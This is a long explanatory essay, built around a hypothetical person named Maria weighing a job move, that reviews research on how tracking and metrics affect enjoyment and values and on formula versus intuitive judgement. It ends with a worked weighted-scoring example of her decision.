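If Maria kept a tally of her evenings out, she would probably go out more, but she might enjoy them less. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) tested this idea on colouring, walking and reading. In each of six experiments, some participants could see how much they had done and others couldn't. Participants earned nothing extra for doing more, and afterwards they rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7.

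| Activity | People in the experiment | Enjoyment without a count | Enjoyment with a count | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 105 | 5.13 | 4.63 | 0.062 |
| Walking | 95 | 5.33 | 4.82 | 0.030 |
| Walking | 100 | 5.21 | 4.47 | 0.001 |
| Reading | 310 | 5.97 | 5.19 | 0.003 |
| Reading | 236 | 5.64 | 5.27 | 0.057 |
| Reading | 66 | 5.37 | 4.68 | 0.020 |

(The figures for the experiment with 310 people come from the third or so who read without any description of what reading is for.)

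People with a count usually did more. In ten minutes they coloured an average of 8.7 shapes, compared with 6.9 for people without a count, but they used fewer colours and judges rated their drawings as less creative. In the second walking experiment, people who could see their step count also felt less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

Etkin argues that counting reduces enjoyment because it makes a pleasant activity feel like work. The experiment with 310 readers supports this. When the instructions described reading as useful and educational, people enjoyed it less even without a page count, and adding the count had no clear further effect. Interruption alone does not explain the drop in enjoyment. In a follow-up to the colouring experiment, people who saw a count enjoyed colouring less than people who saw a random letter each time they finished a shape.

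The results point in the same direction, but the evidence is not strong. The samples are small and several *p*-values are close to 0.05. In the last experiment, 9 of the 33 people with a page count wanted to keep reading, compared with 16 of the 33 without one. Etkin reports a *p*-value of 0.041 for this difference, but a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives about 0.08.

The effects on walking are also suspiciously large. In the first walking experiment, people who could see their count typically took about 2.6 times as many steps as people whose counter was taped shut. Ty Ferguson and colleagues (2022) combined 39 reviews of wearable activity trackers and found a far smaller gain, about 1,800 steps a day. Perhaps some people in the experiment took less care with a counter they couldn't read. Ferguson's team also found that effects on quality of life were small and often not statistically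 significant, so the discontent Etkin measured after one day may not last.

People seem not to expect tracking to do any harm. When Etkin offered 104 people a step count, 88% wanted it, and on average they predicted that it would make walking more enjoyable. This weakens some of the evidence in favour of tracking. *Living by the numbers* describes two experiments with 331 people in which tracking fitness or a carbon footprint raised *anticipated* motivation, but Etkin's participants also anticipated a benefit. Both results could still be right, since few people cut their carbon footprint for fun and tracking it would spoil little enjoyment.

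None of these experiments had people count their time with friends. An evening with friends is closer to reading for pleasure than to a carbon footprint, so Etkin's explanation predicts that counting would do some harm.

### Watching one's own happiness

Checking may harm happiness even more, because it can become part of the experience. In *The Pursuit and Assessment of Happiness Can Be Self-Defeating* (2003), Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein had people listen to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. Some only listened, some tried to feel as happy as possible, and some kept rating their happiness as the music played. Both trying to be happy and rating their happiness made people less happy.

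The same researchers asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve in 1999. Most were disappointed by the night, especially those who had expected the most. That result is weaker evidence, because people with the highest hopes for a party probably overestimated it, just as Maria overestimates the choir with the best reviews.

The Stravinsky result depends partly on the choice of music, a harsh and tense ballet. Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon (2013) tested the same idea with cheerful music by Aaron Copland, and people who tried to feel happier ended up in a better mood than people who just listened. Trying to be happy may therefore backfire mainly when there is little to be happy about.

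Iris Mauss and colleagues (2011) gave 69 women one of two invented newspaper articles, one of which praised happiness, and then showed them a film clip. Women who had read about happiness enjoyed a cheerful clip less than the others, apparently because they were disappointed with their own reactions. The two groups reacted similarly to a sad clip, perhaps because nobody expects to feel happy while watching one. In a 2012 experiment with 43 people, Mauss's team reported that a similar push to value happiness made people feel lonelier.

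These samples are tiny, but the group later used questionnaires and diaries from 1,815 people to separate two things the early studies had mixed together (Felicia Zerwas, Mauss and colleagues, 2024). *Aspiring* to happiness means treating it as an important goal, while *concern* about happiness means judging how happy one is and worrying about the answer. Only concern was associated with lower well-being. Unhappy people have more reason to worry about their happiness, so part of the link probably comes from low well-being causing concern.

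The pattern also varies between countries. Brett Ford and colleagues (2015) found that students who were keener to pursue happiness had lower well-being in the United States but higher well-being in Russia and East Asia.

Apart from the continual ratings during the Stravinsky, none of this research tested the effect of rating happiness with a number. It is still relevant because a score makes it easier for people to judge their happiness and encourages them to do it more often. An app that asks someone for a mood rating six times a day might pose this risk, but a government survey of a sample of adults once a year hardly does.

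### The job seekers who earned more

In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz followed 548 students from 11 American colleges as they looked for their first jobs. A questionnaire measured how far each student tended to search for the best option instead of accepting one that was good enough. The students who searched for the best found jobs with average starting salaries of about $44,500, 20% more than the $37,100 average for the others. Yet they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt more anxious and pessimistic during the search.

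The questionnaire measured a general habit, not whether the students had made salary their target, so it does not show that they chased salary and neglected what they really wanted. Iyengar and colleagues suggested instead that these students relied more on outside advice and kept thinking about jobs they had not taken. Some may also have been dissatisfied people who would have complained about any job.

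Later researchers questioned whether wanting the best is linked to unhappiness. Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse (2008) argued that the original questionnaire mixed high standards with regret and indecision. When they measured only the wish for the best, it was no longer clearly related to unhappiness. Nicole Giacopelli and colleagues (2013) compared three such questionnaires among working adults. The link with job satisfaction depended on which one they used, and none predicted it particularly well. Although the study of job seekers is good evidence that a higher salary can go with lower satisfaction, it is weak evidence that the salary figure changed what anyone wanted.

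### Value capture

Nguyen (2024) argues in *Value Capture* that a number can change the aims of the people who use it. A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two old friends who wore Fitbits (wristbands that count steps). The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but only the steps came with a score.

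*Value capture* happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person or group has values that are rich or subtle, or is still working out what they value.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of a value, which is usually simpler and often a number.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

Using a proxy doesn't meet the third condition if the user stays in control of it. Nguyen describes someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy after too many hours at a laptop. That is hard to aim at on a busy day, so the person aims at a step count instead. After a few months they ask whether they feel better, and keep, change or drop the count depending on the answer, so they are still judging it by their wider idea of health. John and Shelley might have described themselves this way when they bought their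 Fitbits. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started this way and later forgot what the steps were for.

This makes capture hard to detect from outside. A captured walker and a controlled one may take the same ten thousand steps every day for years. They differ in what they would do if the steps began to hurt their knees, and they may not know which kind of walker they are until that happens.

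Capture can also leave people's stated values unchanged. Nguyen describes an academic who sincerely claims to care about truth and understanding but judges each article by how many people cite it, and then writes more articles like the highly cited ones. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because the number replaces the value when the person makes decisions. Quantification fixation looks like a brief, mild version of it, since the people choosing restaurants didn't change their minds about what was important either.

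### Values that fit

Nguyen considers several explanations of why capture is harmful and defends one of them in detail. The argument starts from the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people acquire specific goals. They try a goal for a while, notice whether life under it is absorbing or dull, and adjust it. Over time the goal comes to fit their own temperament and circumstances. An institution's metric has to mean the same thing to thousands of strangers, so its designers can't fit it to any of them, and its users can't alter it. People who adopt it as it stands therefore give up the adjustments that would have made the goal suit them. (Neth's explanation of the harm relies on what the metric omits, not on whether it fits the person.)

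Rock climbing is Nguyen's main example. Climbers grade routes by difficulty, and most beginners try to work their way up the scale. Nguyen tried this and was miserable. Looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as possible was far more rewarding for Nguyen, though another climber might thrive on the grades.

One attraction of this argument is that it is compatible with people getting most of their values from parents, friends and teachers. Nguyen objects only to keeping those values unchanged. The objection applies even if people agreed to the metric. Nguyen compares adopting a metric to agreeing to a software licence, whose terms the user can accept or reject but not edit.

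The tailoring argument's weak point is its reliance on feedback. Boredom and dread may show that a goal is wrong for someone, or only that it is hard at first. Nguyen avoided most exercise for two decades, thinking of it as miles on a treadmill, and discovered its pleasures only after trying several sports. Someone who relied on the first few weeks of feedback might have given up on exercise altogether, while a step count might have kept them going. Feedback can also fail when someone enjoys pursuing a bad goal. Nguyen admits that a captured person may be energetic and wholehearted, like a businessman who cares only about money and loves his life. If his experience gives him no reason to change, the tailoring argument offers little basis for criticism, and a critic would have to argue that money is not worth caring about that much.

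### The law school rankings

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder provide Nguyen's main evidence that capture happens. For *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), they interviewed more than 200 people connected with American law schools and studied what applicants wrote to each other online. They report that applicants used to compare schools with different missions. Some trained corporate lawyers, some valued academic research, and others served poor communities nearby. Choosing between them made applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the magazine *US News & World Report* began to publish a ranking, most applicants started from that instead.

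The ranking formula did not count service to a local community. A school that kept serving one fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants, so most schools turned to what raised their rank, mainly the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates.

Nguyen treats the schools' response as a problem of incentives, since deans could follow the ranking without believing in it, but thinks many of the applicants were captured. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. Employers look at the ranking too, so an applicant who wants a good job has reason to care about it. Applicants who post on forums about law schools probably also care more about rankings than those who don't. To show capture, researchers would need to find applicants who still preferred the higher-ranked school after learning that the difference wouldn't affect their careers.

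The Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, comes closer to such a test because no money depends on it. The committee that produced it warned in a long report that the index was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose research Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and became intensely concerned with their rank. Fear of embarrassing headlines may still have given politicians an incentive to care about it.

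In November 2022 Yale and Harvard law schools announced that they would stop giving data to U.S. News, and dozens of other law schools followed. The magazine kept ranking them but changed its formula to give less weight to test scores and grades and more to jobs and bar exam results. So a metric isn't always as rigid as Nguyen suggests, at least when famous institutions act together, though an individual applicant still can't change the ranking.

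### Why scores are fun in games

In *The Score* (2026), a book for general readers, Nguyen asks why scoring systems bring so much freedom and pleasure to games when similar systems make schools and workplaces duller. Part of the answer is that players take on a goal for the sake of pursuing it. A climber goes up a cliff even though there is an easy path round the back, because the climber wants the struggle. When the game is over, the goal no longer matters, and the players can try another game with a different goal.

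A score makes success clear. In ordinary life, people find it hard to say what they want, whether they have got it and how to weigh it against other things. Nguyen describes games as a brief refuge from these difficulties. Metrics bring some of the same relief into work and study, which is a large part of their appeal. But a game designer can choose a scoring rule because it makes playing enjoyable, while an administrator needs a measure that different offices can record and compare. Students also can't set their grades aside the way players can set aside a score when the game ends.

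This explains a good deal, but the difference between games and institutions is one of degree. Nguyen climbed as a hobby, and the grades still made him miserable. A language app that counts consecutive days of practice is a game its users can quit at any time, yet some will do a pointless two-minute lesson at midnight to save a long streak. The ability to set the score aside protects players, but a score can weaken that ability even when nothing outside the game depends on the score.

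### People who want to be captured

Many people buy a tracker because they expect it to change what they care about from day to day. They want to exercise, know they won't feel like it at six in the morning, and hope the step count will get them out of bed. Nguyen accepts that this kind of capture can look like a gain in self-control.

In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) used surveys, experiments and web data, with 8,101 observations or participants in all. They found that people prefer to track behaviour they consider important, within their control and not too private. Exercise fits that description well. Friendship is important, but it is private and depends on someone else, so people who track only what fits will have numbers for exercise and none for friends, which is the mixture that produces quantification fixation.

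Choosing a tracker may not protect people from its drawbacks. In Etkin's first walking experiment, people could decline the step counter, and those who accepted it still enjoyed walking less than the comparison group. But only four people declined, so the experiment provides little evidence about the smaller group of people who buy one.

In the tailoring argument, the step count replaces an idea of health that a person has refined over years. But without the count, someone with a weak will may not exercise at all. For that person, a crude goal they will follow is better than a subtle one they won't, at least until the habit is established. Etkin's results suggest the habit may not last without the number, since people who had seen a page count read about 11% less than the others once it disappeared. That test lasted only two minutes, so it can't show whether someone who takes off a tracker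 after a year will stop walking.

### What shared numbers make possible

Groups also accept crude values because their members need to agree. Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalised account of a campaign to defend the humanities at a university. The campaigners wanted targets that they could put to the administration and that changing representatives could follow for years. They settled on 5% more faculty positions and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work but could think of no way to track it. The campaigners lost the subtler goals because they had to work together, not because an outsider imposed the targets. Nguyen calls this process *value swamping*.

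Shared numbers also let people check whether they have received what someone promised them. Land in England was once measured in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, which is closer to what a farmer cares about than an acre is. But a hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could judge how big it should be. If a distant king promised each of his soldiers a hide, an official could hand over a bog and claim it was a hide. A soldier who was owed ten acres might still get a bog, but if it was smaller than ten acres, he could prove it by having it measured.

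Nguyen grants most of this and does not claim that value capture is always wrong. Vaccination and carbon emissions need large-scale cooperation, so a clear common target is probably worth what it leaves out. The benefit is harder to see when millions of people share one definition of fitness or of a good family life. Nguyen therefore recommends *value federalism*, in which people share some values with a whole society, share others with a small community and hold some alone, much as a country makes some laws nationally and others locally.

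This division of labour seems right, but it requires people to use a number at work without letting it influence the rest of their lives. Good intentions may not be enough. A manager can sincerely believe that a friendly office matters as much as sales and still promote the person with the better sales figures, because only the sales come as a number.

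## How well people judge without a formula

A manager who distrusts sales figures can instead promote whoever seems best overall. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement by comparing two ways of using the same facts. In *formula judgement*, a fixed rule combines the facts, for instance by adding up test scores. In *holistic judgement*, a person combines the facts in their head, using experience or intuition. Researchers then score both against a *criterion*, an outcome recorded later, such as a student's grades.

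### Seventy years of comparisons

The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published the first major review comparing formulas with skilled people's judgment in 1954. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, he covered twenty studies on subjects including academic performance and parole violations, and formulas did as well or better in almost all of them. Many of his colleagues reacted with hostility. Three decades later, in a remark quoted in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Meehl said that no other controversy in social science had so many varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction".

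People often judge about as accurately as a formula, but they rarely do better. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and people were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In about half of the studies, people and formulas were about equally accurate.

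The gap is wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies of job applicants and students. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and later outcomes.

| Outcome | Formula | Holistic judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
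| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If the scores follow bell curves, a formula with a correlation of 0.44 picks the better of two random applicants about 65% of the time, and a judge with a correlation of 0.28 does so about 59% of the time. The judges knew the jobs and the organisations, and many had more information than the formula used.

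Two details favour the judges. A formula fitted to past cases partly fits chance patterns in them, and when Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest correction they could for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. The last row also includes a small 1964 study in which the teaching staff's ratings of 38 students correlated at 0.74 with their later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

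Recent research on courts is more mixed. In the experiments covered by *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, people sometimes predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm and sometimes did worse. In some experiments, participants were told after each guess whether they were right, which doesn't happen in a courtroom. Participants did considerably worse without that feedback. Real judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, apparently because they gave too much weight to whatever stood out about a case.

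Formulas also fail, especially with rare events. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites a review of 17 formulas whose accuracy in predicting a future suicide was "near zero". One reason is that suicide is rare. Suppose that 1 patient in 1,000 will die by suicide within a year, and that a formula flags 80% of such patients and 10% of everyone else. It will flag about 100 patients in every 1,000, and on average fewer than one of them will die by suicide that year.

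### Why simple addition works

Even a simple formula can predict better than people. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes an attempt to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate its graduate students. The formula used each applicant's test score, their undergraduate grades and how selective their college was. Dawes converted each measure to standard deviations from the average and added them with equal weight. The total correlated at 0.48 with the later ratings. The admissions committee's judgements correlated at 0.19, although only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings.

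Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also tried random weights. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each problem and fixed only the direction in which each fact counted, so that better grades always helped an applicant.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
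| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even formulas with random weights did better than the average judge. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' observations did.

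People misjudge partly because they are inconsistent. They weigh the same fact heavily in one case and lightly in the next, and these changes rarely reflect insight. This is why a formula fitted to a judge's past decisions usually predicts outcomes better than the judge does.

Equal weights also do well because the exact weights often matter little. Suppose that two facts, *X* and *Y*, have the same spread and a correlation of *r*. One formula adds *X + 2Y* and another adds *2X + Y*. The correlation between their totals is

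*(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)*

If two formulas use the same two facts but each gives double weight to a different one, their results still mostly agree. They correlate at 0.80 when the facts are unrelated, and at 0.93 when the facts correlate at 0.5, as test scores and grades might. Weights fitted to data can do worse than equal weights, because they pick up chance patterns unless there are 15 or 20 cases for every fact.

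Dawes adds that this works as long as the facts aren't negatively correlated. That condition matters a great deal to Maria, because jobs that pay more may tend to leave less time for friends. If pay and free time have a correlation of −0.5 across the jobs she could get, the two formulas correlate at only 0.50. At −0.8 they don't correlate at all. Equal weights are a good default for choosing students, since a strong applicant tends to be strong in several ways, but a much poorer one when getting more of one good means giving up another.

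### What counts as a correct prediction

Dawes once used a simple formula to judge companionship, subtracting a couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. He thought of it when a doctor asked whether he could predict how well the doctor and his wife got along. A colleague had data on 42 couples. Of the 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. In a second study, of 27 people, the difference between the two rates correlated at 0.40 with how happy they said they were.

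A third study, of 28 couples in Texas, found a correlation of 0.81, but the researchers asked people how happy they were only after they had kept the tally. One participant saw the figures and decided to get a divorce. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) therefore recommends asking about the quality of the relationship first. The formula describes existing relationships, so its success doesn't contradict the failure of dating questionnaires to predict who would be attracted to whom.

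All these studies need a criterion, and here it was what people said about their own happiness. In the hiring studies it was supervisors' ratings, promotions and training results. If supervisors overrate confident employees, a formula that gives higher scores to confident applicants will predict the ratings well and look accurate, because it repeats the supervisors' mistake. A committee may also want something that nobody records, such as colleagues who are generous with their time. It could choose exactly the people it wanted and still score 0.19, because the criterion measured something else.

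The research shows that formulas predict recorded outcomes, but it does not establish whether those outcomes measure what is good for people. This matters less for some outcomes than for others. Years of survival are close to what a patient with Hodgkin's disease wants, whereas first-year grades are far from what most people want from an education.

Dawes acknowledged that the criteria were "short-term and unprofound", but saw no reason to expect different results with better ones. He argued that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that critics had had 25 years to find a case in which people did better than a formula. The first point is reasonable, but the second is unfair where no good criterion exists, because nobody could demonstrate such a case without one.

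He also recommended adding up the facts when the real goal can't be measured, such as a graduate's "professional self-actualization" twenty years later. That recommendation goes beyond his evidence, but one of his reasons still applies. If Maria prefers the new job on Monday and her present one on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, the difference is noise whatever her goal is. A formula removes that noise, but it can't account for anything she left off the list.

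Predicting well is also only part of deciding well. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that even if formulas predict illness better than doctors do, patients aren't necessarily better off when doctors must follow standard guidelines. Two patients with the same risk may reasonably want different treatments. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a formula that a bright eight-year-old could work out. That is good advice for predicting who will break parole, and Maria could follow it to predict her rent, but she would still have to decide how much her friends matter.

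### When intuition has had a chance to learn

The criterion problem affects intuition as well as formulas, because people can't learn from experience to choose better if nobody can tell afterwards whether a choice was good.

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses who made excellent decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it deserves trust under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and people must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess and firefighting meet both conditions well enough. Picking shares fails the first, because any reliable pattern in prices would attract buyers and disappear. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence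 is not good evidence of being right, since people can feel just as sure when there were no reliable cues to learn.

Choosing a long-term partner doesn't meet these conditions well. Most people do it a few times at most, find out years later how it went, and never learn how life with someone else would have gone. But everyone has had thousands of conversations, and an evening is usually enough to find out whether someone is enjoyable to talk to. People can therefore trust their intuition more when deciding whether to see someone again than when deciding whether to marry them. Even quick feedback can mislead, because people influence the outcomes they predict. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them carelessly and gets a small tip. Similarly, someone who decides early in a date that it will be dull may make it dull.

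After a month in a job, Maria will know whether she likes the daily work, and if she has had several jobs, she may have learned which tasks suit her. She has had much less practice at predicting how a career will look in twenty years. A recruiter may interview hundreds of people and still learn little from it, because he never sees how the candidates he rejected would have performed.

How well Maria can judge whether a neighbourhood is safe depends on which kind of safety she means. Within a few evenings she will know better than anyone whether she feels afraid walking home. Burglary is too rare for her to judge the risk from experience, so she should rely on local crime figures for that rather than her impression of the street.

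### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Some psychologists have argued that careful thinking can make a good intuitive judgment worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it.

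The experts' ranking is a questionable criterion, since a student may really prefer runny jam. In a second experiment, Wilson and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by asking students how they felt about posters they had chosen to take home. Some posters showed famous paintings and others were humorous. Of the students who just chose, 5% took a humorous poster, compared with 36% of those who first wrote about their reasons. A few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

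Wilson's explanation is that people write down whatever is easy to put into words and then adjust their preference to match. It is easier to say what is funny about a cartoon than what is appealing about a Monet. If he is right, giving up numbers doesn't prevent omissions, because a list of reasons can also leave out what its writer cares about most. The experiments were small, though, and a poster is simple enough to see all at once, while Maria can't learn what her rent would be by looking at a city.

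Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006) claimed that people make complex choices better if they stop thinking about them. Participants read about four imaginary cars, then spent four minutes either thinking about them or solving word puzzles. When they had read twelve facts about each car, about 60% of the puzzle solvers chose the best one, compared with about a quarter of those who had spent the time thinking. With only four facts per car, thinking worked better. Dijksterhuis concluded that people should leave complicated purchases to unconscious thought.

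Later research doesn't support this. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 399 people, many more than in a typical study of the effect, and found no advantage for distraction. They also combined the earlier studies and found that the apparent benefit came mainly from small, unreliable ones. Sleeping on a decision may still help someone who is tired or upset, but there is no good evidence that the unconscious mind works out the answer overnight. (The original study also defined the best car as the one with the most good features, so its case for intuition used equal weights as the criterion.)

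### Errors that affect these goods

To choose well by intuition, people have to predict how they will feel. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998) asked junior academics how happy they would be some years after getting or failing to get a permanent post. They expected a large difference, but people who had already been through the decision were about equally happy whether or not they had got the post.

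Two studies come close to Maria's situation. David Schkade and Kahneman (1998) asked nearly 2,000 students in the Midwest and California about their lives. Students in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied, largely because of the climate, but the two groups were equally satisfied. People who compare two places think about the differences between them, such as the weather, and forget that most of daily life would be the same. Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) followed students whose university assigned them to halls of residence by lottery. The students expected the hall to affect their happiness much more than it did. They had paid too much attention to location and buildings and too little to the people they would live with.

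Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argue that some of this research exaggerates the error. Researchers may ask people to predict how they will feel *about* an event but later ask how they feel in general, and people tend to answer those questions differently. People predict more accurately when the questions match. This criticism applies less easily to the lottery result, which concerns how much difference a hall makes to general happiness. Maria should probably expect the new city to matter less than it seems to now, but the students undervalued company, so losing daily contact with her friends may still matter a lot.

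Feelings also respond weakly to quantity. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Each person saw only one number and probably pictured a single oil-soaked bird. Other surveys have found less of this *scope neglect*, but it is a danger when someone decides by imagining a scene. Maria may picture a sad goodbye at a railway station and feel much the same whether she would then see her friends three times a year or twelve, so counting the visits would help her.

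Vivid dangers have a similar effect on judgements of security. Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay for life insurance on a flight. On average, they offered $14.12 for cover against terrorism and $12.03 for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads in the following year as a result. The estimate depends on what would have happened without the attacks, but an increase in deaths is plausible because driving a long distance is far more dangerous than flying it.

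People also tend to favour whatever they already have. Raymond Hartman and colleagues (1991) asked electricity customers in California, some with a reliable supply and others with frequent power cuts, to choose between combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred the service they already had, and only about 6% of each group wanted the other group's. Some may have adapted sensibly, by buying candles or a generator. But Maria might be just as reluctant to move if she had grown up in the new city and received an offer in her present one.

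### Twenty thousand coin tosses

It is hard to show that such reluctance is a mistake, because people who change their lives differ from people who don't. In Levitt (2020), *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt got around this problem by inviting people who couldn't make up their minds to let a simulated coin on a website decide. Between 2013 and 2014 they made 22,511 usable tosses. The most common ready-made question, with 2,186 tosses, was whether to quit a job. Others were about ending a relationship, having a child or getting a tattoo. In most cases heads meant making the change. Participants answered surveys two and six months later, and about 30% named a friend or relative who could confirm what had happened.

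Many people followed the result of the coin toss. After two months, those who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than those who got tails. For important decisions, such as those about jobs and relationships, the gap was 11 points. People were also poor at predicting what they would do. Among those who had said before the toss that they would certainly make the change and then got tails, fewer than half had made it two months later.

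Because the coin was random, the two groups were alike on average before the toss. Levitt could therefore estimate the effect of a change on the people whom the coin had swayed:

*effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)*

For important decisions, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier after six months, and 11.2 percentage points more of them had made the change. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives a gain of about 2.15 points for each person whose decision the coin had changed. (The published article describes the happiness scale as having seven points in one place and ten in another. The earlier version, Levitt (2016), also called *Heads or Tails*, gives a scale of 1 to 10, which must be right, because the average answer after six months was above 7.)

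If these people had been as undecided as they seemed, and had judged their options correctly, changing would have made them no happier on average than staying. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. After two months, three-quarters of the people assigned to stay by the coin toss had stayed, but only about half of those assigned to change had changed.

The gain is so large that it is hard to believe. It is almost a quarter of the scale, several times the gap between poor and rich households in the phone data on income. The margin of error is also wide, from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. At two months the estimated gain was 0.55 points, which could easily have been chance. Less important decisions showed no gain at two or six months. For quitting a job, the estimate at six months was 5.2 points, more than half the scale.

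The study provides almost no evidence about the effects of moving house. After two months, the coin had changed the likelihood of moving by only 0.4 percentage points. Dividing by such a small number produced an estimated gain of 56 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451. By six months the estimate was a more sensible 3.2 points, but still too uncertain to show whether moving had helped.

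Levitt examined several ways the results could be wrong. Most participants were fans of his books and podcast, and many never answered the later surveys. People who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply. The estimated gain would be too high if happy people replied more often after heads, and unhappy people after tails. Reports from participants' friends showed no clear sign of this, and the friends also rated people who had made a change as happier. But the coin might have affected people directly. Someone who wanted permission to leave a job may have been unhappier simply because the coin landed tails, which would inflate the estimated benefit of quitting.

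Levitt's study also uses a number, reported happiness, as a "proxy for utility", and he lists this among his caveats. He also asked people whether they had made the right decision, and after two months those whom the coin toss had led to make a change were more likely to say yes. This suggests that the change benefited more than their mood, although people who have left a job or a partner have a strong motive to believe they were right, and the change may have altered what they value. A person's happiness score also doesn't measure how the decision affected anyone else. If Maria tossed a coin, moved and rated her life two points higher six months later, the friends she had left behind, who wouldn't have been surveyed, might rate theirs lower.

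## Ways of using numbers together with judgement

Maria could decide by flipping a coin. If she would rather weigh her options, she could score each one from 0 to 10 on the goods she cares about, weight each score by how much that good matters to her, and add up the results.

### A weighted table for the job offer

Suppose Maria gives her options these scores:

| | Income | Security | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
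| Staying | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Moving | 9 | 7 | 3 |

Let *w* be the share of the total weight that she gives to friends, and suppose that income and security split the rest equally. The totals are

*staying = 5.5(1 − w) + 9w*

*moving = 8(1 − w) + 3w*

Moving scores higher when *w*, the weight given to friends, is small. The totals are equal when 8.5*w* = 2.5, so staying scores higher once *w* exceeds about 29%. Dawes's equal weights would give friends a third of the weight, and staying would score 20 points to moving's 19.

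Maria therefore doesn't need an exact weight for friends. If she is sure it should be at least half, she can stop calculating. If she wavers between 20% and 40%, her choice depends on where in that range the weight falls, and she still has to decide that.

The 29% also depends on the equal split. If all the remaining weight went to income, friends would need 40% for staying to win. If it all went to security, they would need only 14%. In general, staying wins when

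*6 × (weight of friends) > 4 × (weight of income) + 1 × (weight of security)*

Maria can't sensibly choose weights by asking how important friends are in general, because the weights should also depend on the gaps between the two options, which are 6, 4 and 1. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a guide for officials, gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice.

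The guide recommends *swing weighting* instead. On each criterion, the best option scores 100 and the worst scores 0, and the weight reflects how much the difference between them matters. Maria has two options, so moving scores 100 on income and security, and staying scores 100 on friends. Staying wins if keeping her friends nearby matters more to her than the $15,000 and the small gain in security combined. Making this comparison is much better than asking how important friends are, though she could have done it without a table. The method helps more with ten jobs, because nobody can keep them all in mind at once.

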